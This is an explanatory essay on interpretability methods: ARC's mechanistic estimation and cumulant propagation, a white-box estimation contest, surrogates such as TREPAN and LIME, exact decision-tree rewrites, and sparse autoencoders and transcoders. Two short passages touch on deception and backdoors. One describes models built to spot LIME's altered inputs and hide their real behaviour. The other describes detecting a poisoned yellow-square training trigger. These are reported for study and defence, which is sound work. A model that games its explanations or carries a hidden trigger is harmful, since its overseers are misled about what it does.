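The near-equalities add the most bits because two unrelated numbers would agree this closely only about once in 2,048 times. The estimate is almost exact, so it adds practically no further surprise. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation done in training, since training probably had to bring those coefficients together. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, so the claim to full understanding is less secure than the error rate.

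### Networks with 32 and 432 weights

Checking every piece of the function becomes impractical in deeper networks, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The next network ARC studied has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries to replace several checks with one. Its estimates are roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

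The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Some of it is easy to follow. Two neurons, p and q, are almost disconnected from the others and together track the largest number so far, starting from zero. When a number x arrives, p becomes p + q and q becomes ReLU(x − p − q), both computed from the old values. On the list 3, 7, 5, the pair (p, q) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 4), then (7, 0). The sum p + q is always the maximum so far, and q is the amount by which the latest number raised it.

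Three more neurons build on this pair. One tracks the maximum of all the numbers so far except the second-to-last, minus the latest number. Maxima that leave out one number are useful because, when the omitted number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It has 22 hidden neurons and, at 99 per cent, is more accurate than the trained network. Eleven of the trained network's 16 neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one and remain unexplained. The trained network has too few neurons to copy the hand-built design, so it must work differently, at least in part.

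The hand-built network also gives a poor estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The estimate would be 99 per cent, which is 3.7 percentage points too high, and running the trained network on about 33 random inputs would typically give one as close. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

### Proofs and estimates

An earlier form of the idea required proofs instead of estimates. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always proves such a bound, but the proof is then as long as the list of inputs. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works, so its length and the tightness of its bound together measure how well the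 network is understood.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all these errors have the same sign. If a thousand unexplained terms are each 0.01 in size, they could add up to 10, although with random signs their total would typically be about 0.3. For an estimate, we can assume that unexplained terms mostly cancel unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Such an estimate can be useful for a network with many small irregularities, but it comes without a guarantee.

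### Cumulant propagation

In May 2026, ARC published a method that beats sampling on much larger networks, but only if they are untrained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are plain stacks of layers without attention. Its algorithm, cumulant propagation, works out how each layer changes the whole distribution of activations, without running the network on any inputs.

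It describes a distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how widely activations spread and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent standard Gaussians. Their averages are 0, their variances are 1, and all their other cumulants are 0.
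2. At each table of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the incoming activations. An exact formula exists for this.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, replace the ReLU by a sum of polynomials that fits it well over the values it usually receives. Keep the first few terms and calculate the cumulants of the result.
4. Continue to the last layer and read off the averages.

The network that returns the larger of two numbers shows why tracking averages alone is not enough. With standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ − x₂ has an average of 0 and a variance of 2. An algorithm that tracked only averages would put 0 through the ReLU and predict an average output of 0. But the ReLU of a Gaussian with average 0 and variance σ² has an average of σ/√(2π), which is 0.564 here. Adding the average of x₂, which is 0, gives an average output of 0.564. The formula is exact here because the ReLU's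 input is exactly Gaussian.

In later layers, a neuron's preactivation is only approximately Gaussian, because it is a sum of ReLU outputs. If the weights are random, the sum gets closer to a Gaussian as the number of outputs grows. Tracking cumulants up to order K therefore gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of about ε², and each run takes about n² operations per layer, so its running time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error. The algorithm is therefore faster than sampling by a factor of n, apart from constants that grow with depth. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

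At a width of 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking the additional detail of fourth-order cumulants made them do worse than sampling, although the theory implies that wider networks would restore the advantage.

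The results for rare events come closest to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1 in 570,000.

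However, a random network has learned nothing that needs explaining. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which follows the network through training, to be much harder. ARC has had other successes with the same limitation. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, handle problems without learned parameters, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

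Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by reducing an estimate of its error instead of its error on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. The estimation algorithm would probably need a record of training to tell these parts apart.

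### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd then invited the public to find better methods through the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd multiplies the squared error by the share of the computing budget used, down to a minimum share, so a program that uses less compute for the same error can score better. The rules allow any method, including sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would not sample at all.

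The first phase did not support this. Its networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons each, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. The organisers acknowledge in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that began with an analytic estimator, which lost to plain sampling. The entrants replaced it with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

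Some strong entries chose their inputs without using the weights. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs, a grid that covers the possible directions very evenly. For any polynomial of degree five or less, averaging over the grid's directions gives the same result as averaging over all directions. The squared error was 2.7 times lower than that of plain sampling. Faster matrix multiplication also cut the computation to 64 per cent of the budget, and together the two improvements made the score 4.2 times better. Neither depends on what the network computes. According to the contestant's forum post, *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling*, the entry was in 47th place at the time.

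Higher-scoring entries made some use of the weights. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published methods, describes several that ran a similar grid but used trial runs to find neurons they could skip. One team also estimated the activations of an early layer from the weights and used them to correct the grid's answer, which lowered the squared error by 17.6 per cent. The same team's best estimator that did not use sampling had nearly eight times the error of a grid. In these entries, analysis of the weights mostly helped refine an estimate that came from running the network.

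It is less clear how the best entries worked. AIcrowd removed two extreme scores from the top of the first-phase leaderboard, and when the phase closed in August, nobody had published the new leader's method. Its squared error was about a fifth of the grids'. jamesrahenry suspects that the method adapts to each network, because a contestant had proved that fixed grids of that size could hardly improve. The published methods are also not a representative sample. The original post of *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a contestant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

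The networks' shape also favoured sampling. In jamesrahenry's tests, a basic analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate at a width of 256 and a depth of 32. The depth at which sampling overtook the analytic method rose from below 24 layers at a width of 64 to at least 48 at a width of 1,024. The organisers made the second-phase networks 1,024 neurons wide and only 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. These methods recovered, and by 10 September an estimator that tracked third-order cumulants and approximated the fourth had a squared error within about 25 per cent of the leaders' on the public leaderboard. Submissions closed on 17 October. The prizes depend on a separate run on unseen networks, so the leaderboard scores are provisional.

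### Beating sampling without an explanation

The fixed grid shows a gap in the squared-error test. The grid predicts with less compute than sampling, yet it would be the same whatever the network had learned. ARC excludes such methods by requiring an estimate to be mechanistic, but it defines that term only informally.

ARC hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a mathematical condition. Sampling with N runs has a squared error of σ²/N, and summing this over N = 1, 2, 3, … gives σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. A method whose error fell only slightly faster could have a finite total. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves this. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with a finite total and hoped that these would be mechanistic. The search would have been a task defined well enough to give to an AI system.

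Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in December that this is not always possible (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, 2026). An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. They add that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread inputs much as the contest's grids do, often achieve the faster rate without being mechanistic. So the condition is too strict for some problems and too lenient for others. They still believe the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not refute because the principle requires an estimate only to match sampling, not beat it. But deciding whether an estimate counts as an explanation still takes human judgement.

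### Explanations that would fail the test

An explanation can also be useful even when its predictions take no less compute than sampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small led them to predict that repeating the second name would cause errors, and it did. They could not have derived the 23.4 per cent error rate from the circuit, and a few hundred runs would give that figure with less compute than any analysis. The circuit was useful because it helped them choose which sentences to try. A test based on average performance over a fixed set of inputs does not measure this benefit. It also does not measure the benefit of finding the bug that Alex found in the MD5 network, because the bug makes almost no difference to the average output.

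Conversely, an explanation could pass ARC's tests without helping people understand the network. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". For someone trying to repair a network or decide what to test next, a partial explanation in plain words may be more useful than an unreadable one that gives accurate estimates.

ARC's standard is harder to dismiss when the question is whether a network will ever do something disastrous. A partial explanation can identify one way the network might fail, but it cannot rule out other failures arising from the parts it leaves out. In the 432-weight network, those parts include 11 of the 16 neurons.

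## The view that a surrogate need only imitate the outputs

ARC starts from a network's weights. An older approach uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the outputs, and fit a readable surrogate model to the pairs. No part of the surrogate has to correspond to a neuron. Some researchers build surrogates that also copy the network's internal layers, but on this view most users don't need that.

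People affected by a decision usually want to know which inputs led to it. Someone refused a loan asks whether the reason was income or an old debt, and a list of neurons would not answer that. A surrogate that only imitates outputs can also be built for any model, including one whose owner keeps the weights secret. And the trained network can label any number of new inputs for the surrogate to learn from, whereas real labels, such as confirmed diagnoses, are scarce.

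### Growing a tree by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, made use of this endless supply of labels in the mid-1990s. Their program, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, which is a series of tests that leads to an answer. Ordinary tree-growing programs divide a fixed set of examples at every test, so the tests near the bottom depend on very few examples. TREPAN generates new ones:

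1. It runs the network on the training examples and uses the network's outputs as labels, in place of the real ones.
2. It picks the leaf with the most room for improvement. The score is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree.
3. It creates random inputs that pass all the tests leading to that leaf, and runs the network on them until it has at least 1,000 examples.
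4. It adds the test that best separates the network's classes.
5. It stops splitting a branch when nearly all the inputs there get the same class, and stops altogether at 15 tests.

For example, a leaf that receives 40 per cent of inputs and matches the network on 90 per cent of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10 per cent and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first. A single test can check whether at least two of three conditions hold, which would otherwise need several separate tests.

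Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks. They compared the results with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees from the real labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

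TREPAN's trees predicted the real labels better than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, averaging 10 tests for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5's trees. So imitating a network can be a better way to get a readable model than learning from the data directly.

These networks were small, with at most 40 hidden neurons in a single layer. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately, so some of its random patients may have a combination of age, blood pressure and symptoms that no real patient has.

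### Explaining one output at a time

A large image or text classifier may have no small tree that matches it everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore explained one output at a time. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model that only has to match the classifier near one input. For an input x, it looks for

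ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G.

Here f is the classifier, G is a family of simple models such as weighted sums, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures the mismatch between f and g over a set of altered copies of x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is a copy of x with some parts missing, such as words in a message or patches in a photograph, and z′ is a list of 1s and 0s that records which parts remain. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. For text, the penalty is a limit on the number of words the explanation may use.

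Suppose a classifier gives a two-word message, "Posting argument", a probability of 0.9 of coming from a newsgroup about atheism. There are four possible copies, and we can choose some plausible weights for them:

| Words kept | Classifier f | Weight πₓ | Local fit g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "Posting" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| "argument" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

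The weighted sum with the smallest L is g = 0.30 + 0.54 × Posting + 0.04 × argument, where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier's output is therefore almost entirely due to "Posting". The fit is off by 0.02 for the original message and by 0.10 for the empty one, which has the lowest weight. It also misses that "argument" on its own lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.3, because a weighted sum has to give a word the same effect whichever other words are present.

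Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case much like this one. A classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was 94 per cent accurate on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset and would probably do badly on other messages about religion. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, but LIME did, without examining the classifier's internals.

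LIME has limitations, some of which Ribeiro and colleagues point out themselves. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, removing patches will not reveal the reason. If the classifier's output changes in a complicated way even close to x, no weighted sum will fit well, though LIME can report how poor the fit is. LIME also relies on altered inputs that do not look real, such as a message with half its words missing. Later researchers exploited this by building models that recognised such inputs and gave innocuous outputs on them, so LIME's explanations hid what the models did with real data.

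### When the surrogate must be exact

A surrogate for a ReLU network need not leave anything out. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), Aytekin showed how to rewrite a network as a tree with exactly the same outputs. Villani and McBurney gave a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023). Each test in the tree checks whether a neuron is on, meaning that its weighted sum is above zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network only multiplies and adds, and these steps combine into a single linear formula, which goes in the leaf.

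The network that returns the larger of two numbers has one neuron, so its tree has one test, "is x₁ greater than x₂?", and two leaves, y = x₁ and y = x₂. In this case the tree is easier to read than the network.

Aytekin also trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but many are impossible to reach. If x is below −1.16, for example, there is no point in testing whether it is below 0.32. Removing the redundant tests leaves five formulas:

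| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The tree is a complete account of what the network computes, and it is easy to use. The network has not learned that x and −x have the same square, since its pieces break at −1.16 on one side and at 1 on the other. Near x = 0.11 its output is about −0.24, although no square is negative. At x = 10 it gives about 32 instead of 100. Because the tree is exact, it predicts this error as reliably as the others, even though 10 is far outside the training range.

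Unfortunately, the tree can need a leaf for every on-off pattern, and 30 neurons allow up to 2³⁰ of them, about a billion. Many of these may never occur, for geometric reasons. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight conceivable patterns is impossible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the general count for m neurons in one layer and n inputs, provided that the weights have no special alignment:

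C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 30 neurons, this gives 466 patterns with two inputs and about 53 million with ten. With 30 inputs or more, all 2³⁰ patterns occur. Even a small photograph has hundreds of pixels, so this limit does not help with images.

In deeper networks, the lines bend wherever they cross those of earlier layers, and in principle the number of patterns can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick showed that networks with random weights have far fewer patterns than this maximum on average. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the patterns in two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. The count stayed near half the square of the number of neurons throughout training. For 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 patterns out of 2⁶⁰ conceivable ones. But a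 slice is a tiny part of the space, so the total for the network could still be enormous.

One can also keep only the patterns that real data produce. A thousand training examples can produce at most a thousand patterns, however many neurons there are. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build branches only for those patterns. They estimate from their timings that their algorithm, RENTT, would convert a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in 3 to 30 minutes, while an earlier exact algorithm would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. But the tree has no branch for a new pattern until somebody adds one, which requires the network's weights.

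Pruning makes the tree possible to store, but it is still too complicated to read. Aytekin's example had only one input, so each test was a simple comparison such as x < 0.32. With more inputs, each test compares a weighted sum of all of them with zero. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and a network with 30 neurons, following a single path involves 30 sums of 784 terms each, or 23,520 weights. The tree just writes out the network's own arithmetic case by case. It is also finite only if the activation function consists of straight pieces, as the ReLU does. A smooth activation function would need infinitely many branches.

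Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the formula in each leaf to calculate how much each input contributed to the output. On test cases with known answers, their method gave the expected contributions, while LIME and other common methods did not. They add that "importance" can mean several things, so such a comparison may favour the definition its authors prefer.

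### Pointing to training examples

Another way to explain an output is to show which training examples the input resembles. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, do this with a linear surrogate that has an enormous number of features. For each input, they calculate how much the network's output would change if each weight in turn increased slightly. This gives one number per weight, or one per weight per class if the network has several classes. Two inputs count as similar if their lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. A function that scores similarity this way is called a kernel.

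The larger-of-two-numbers network has four weights, so each input gets four numbers, one per weight. They are (5, 2, 3, 2) for the input (5, 2), (4, 1, 3, 1) for (4, 1), and (0, 0, 0, 5) for (2, 5), where the neuron is off. On a scale where 1 means that two of these lists point in the same direction, the input (5, 2) has a similarity of 0.98 to (4, 1) and 0.31 to (2, 5). The kernel therefore groups inputs that the network handles in the same way.

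The surrogate's score for a class is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to all N training examples, plus a constant:

score(x) = w₁κ(x, x₁) + … + w_N κ(x, x_N) + b

where κ is the similarity. Each term is one training example's contribution, so the explanation accounts for the surrogate's entire score.

To check the surrogate, Engel and colleagues ranked test inputs by the probability that each model gave to the correct class. The rank correlation between the surrogate and the network was between 0.70 and 0.88 in eight experiments, which included image classifiers and the language model BERT. For the image classifier ResNet18 it was 0.78, which means that, ignoring ties, the two models ranked about 89 per cent of pairs of inputs in the same order. Comparing accuracy would have made the match look closer, since the surrogate was within 0.3 percentage points of ResNet18, but two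 models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

The surrogate was good at tracing sabotage. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of a network's training images and gave those images a false label, so the network learned to give that label to any image with a yellow square. They flagged a test image as sabotaged if at least three of the five training images most similar to it were sabotaged. This caught every sabotaged test image, with almost no false alarms.

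The results were less readable as explanations than one might hope, because no small group of training examples dominated any output that Engel and colleagues looked at. Each score was the sum of many small contributions, so they warn that showing only the top few examples can mislead. Their method also fits the idea of imitating outputs only loosely. Calculating the similarities requires the network's weights, and they fitted the surrogate to the training labels rather than to the network's outputs, so its resemblance to the network comes from the features.

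### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a simpler explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, we could use it instead of the model. If an explanation is right in 90 per cent of cases, the people in the other 10 per cent are given a false account of the model's decision.

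The exact tree avoids this objection, but it has to be complex to do so. The rule "return the larger number" is simple and exact, but it supports Rudin's point, because nobody who had the rule would need the network.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, but they argued that it should at least be faithful near the input it explains. This is enough for many purposes. For example, the weight that LIME gives to "Posting" does not have to be exact to show that something is wrong with the classifier.

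Partial accuracy is harder to accept when the explanation is meant to justify a decision about one person. TREPAN's trees for heart disease disagreed with the network on about one patient in 17. These disagreements are easy to find by running both models and comparing their outputs, but the comparison will not reveal cases in which both give the same diagnosis for different reasons.

Image classifiers provide some evidence that simplifying an explanation removes real information about the network. A common way to explain a classifier's output is to map how sensitive it is to each pixel. These maps look grainy, so many methods smooth them. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the grain partly reflects abrupt changes in what the network computes, which ReLUs encourage. A smoothed map therefore describes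 a smoother surrogate rather than the network itself. When they trained networks with a rounded version of the ReLU, the unsmoothed maps became simpler.

Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start when the stakes are high. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* supports this with the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often predict almost equally well, so one can choose a readable model among them. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results suggest another option, which is to use the surrogate as the model. TREPAN's tree was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the network, while the tree that C4.5 grew from the real labels was 13.5 points less accurate. A hospital willing to accept the smaller loss could use TREPAN's tree to make the diagnoses, and it would then not matter how faithfully the tree imitated the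 network.

### Matching the network and matching the data

TREPAN's surrogate predicted the real labels better than a similar model trained on them. Eshbaugh found the opposite with linear models of medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.9186, but it scored 0.67 on the real costs. The network scored 0.87 on those costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78.

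The surrogate imitated the network fairly well, which is what it was fitted to do. Its loss to the direct fit is unsurprising, because the direct fit is by definition the linear model with the smallest squared error on the data used to fit it. But the result shows that a surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss the most useful part of a network. The network beat the direct fit because it had learned something that no linear model can express, and a linear surrogate has to leave that out. A fidelity of 0.92 is therefore not enough reason to rely on the surrogate to find out what drives insurance costs.

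Part of this gap, though, may come from how the models were fitted or tested. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same data, these figures would imply that adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

The risk is clearer in Eshbaugh's other real dataset, California house prices. The network and its linear surrogate were trained only on the middle 80 per cent of homes by income. For the lowest-income tenth, fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. Researchers have seen comparable failures when simplified transformers are given unfamiliar inputs. For the highest-income tenth, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, with a typical error of 0.84 against the network's 0.93. Within the training range, the network had been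 the better predictor, with a typical error of 0.52 against the surrogate's 0.72.

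## The view that a larger, sparser surrogate reveals the computation

A surrogate that only has to match a network's outputs can compute them by any method. Many recent surrogates must also reproduce what the network's layers compute, and they are usually much larger than the layers they replace.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a trained network is a compressed version of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at a time. If so, expanding the network should make it easier to understand. The larger version would have more parts, but each would have a single meaning, and a reader would need only the few that are active on a given input.

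### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder unfolds a network's activations at one point. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights called the encoder and decoder, and b and c are biases. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the sum penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

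In the earlier example of superposition, three arrows share two neurons: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If B is active at strength 2, the neurons' values are (−1, 1.73), and neither value alone shows which feature is responsible. If the autoencoder uses the three arrows as both its encoder and its decoder, the encoder computes −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns 2B, which is the original (−1, 1.73). The ReLU's output has three numbers instead of two, but only one is nonzero, and it corresponds to a single feature, B.

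In that example, if A and B are both active at strength 1, each registers as only 0.5, so the decoder returns half of the original activity. The missing half is a reconstruction error. Autoencoders trained on real networks also have reconstruction errors.

Autoencoder features seem easier to understand than single neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues studied image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and process them with a transformer. They asked 16 people from outside the field to rate features and neurons. Participants found the features more interpretable at every layer, as did the researchers in their own blind ratings.

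### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes a network's activations at one point, but it does not explain how the network gets from one point to the next. A transformer alternates attention with MLP layers, which are layers of neurons that process the information at each word separately. Suppose researchers find a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer and see that, in one sentence, it activates another feature after the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this does not show whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames would activate it too. Answering these questions in general would require tracing the effect through many neurons, because an autoencoder feature is usually a mix of many neurons.

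They therefore replaced the MLP layer itself. A transcoder has the same equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce the MLP layer's output instead of reproducing its own input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The result is a wider MLP layer with few active neurons. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same word is

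(earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. With a decoder vector of (2, 1), an encoder vector of (0.5, 1) and an activation of 3, the contribution is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Only the 3 depends on the sentence. The connection of 2 is fixed, so researchers can calculate it without running the model at all.

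The same calculation shows which word pieces feed a feature directly. For one transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, those with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. Dunefsky and colleagues also examined 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features in random order, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The difference is too small to show that transcoders are better, but replacing the computation did not seem to make the features harder to interpret.

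### Cross-layer transcoders

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to every later layer as well as its own. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, train one such model to stand in for all of a network's MLP layers. Number these layers from 1 to L, and let xₗ and yₗ be the input and output of the MLP in layer l. The transcoder works as follows:

1. In each layer, the encoder computes the feature activations aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ). The JumpReLU function leaves numbers above a learned threshold unchanged and turns the rest into zero.
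2. The estimate of layer l's output adds up contributions from that layer's features and those of all earlier layers: ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ.
3. The reconstruction loss is the sum of ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² over all layers.
4. The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ) over all features. Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose.

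The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds almost 1. The penalty is therefore roughly the number of active features.

Writing to many layers takes many decoders. A feature in layer 1 needs L decoder vectors, one in layer 2 needs L − 1, and one in the last layer needs only one. With N features per layer, that makes

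N(L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = NL(L + 1)/2

decoder vectors. Separate transcoders for each layer would need NL, so the cross-layer version needs (L + 1)/2 times as many. Anthropic's research model has 18 layers, but the first has no MLP, so L is 17 and the factor is 9. The encoders are the same size either way, which makes the cross-layer transcoder about five times as large overall.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the chains of features that researchers have to follow. Language models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and separate transcoders for each layer need a new copy of the feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in layer 1. In a comparison on a single prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output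 was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

A shorter path is easier to read, but it may leave out steps in the model's computation. On the Copenhagen prompt, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model does this too, the cross-layer version leaves out part of its mechanism.

### Running the surrogate in the network's place

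A replacement model is the original network with transcoder estimates in place of its MLP outputs and its attention layers unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from their 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, which excluded the easiest predictions.

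They also trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest had 235 active features per token, so fewer than one in 100,000 was active at a time. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

Errors build up when the transcoder replaces every layer. It was trained on the original network's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives activations that earlier errors have already altered. A 50 per cent match is a considerable achievement for a model with none of the original neurons, but on the other half of the test prompts the surrogate would explain a different answer from the one the original network gave.

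To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They also record the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep their size in check.
2. They freeze both at the recorded values.
3. For every layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's estimate.

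The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

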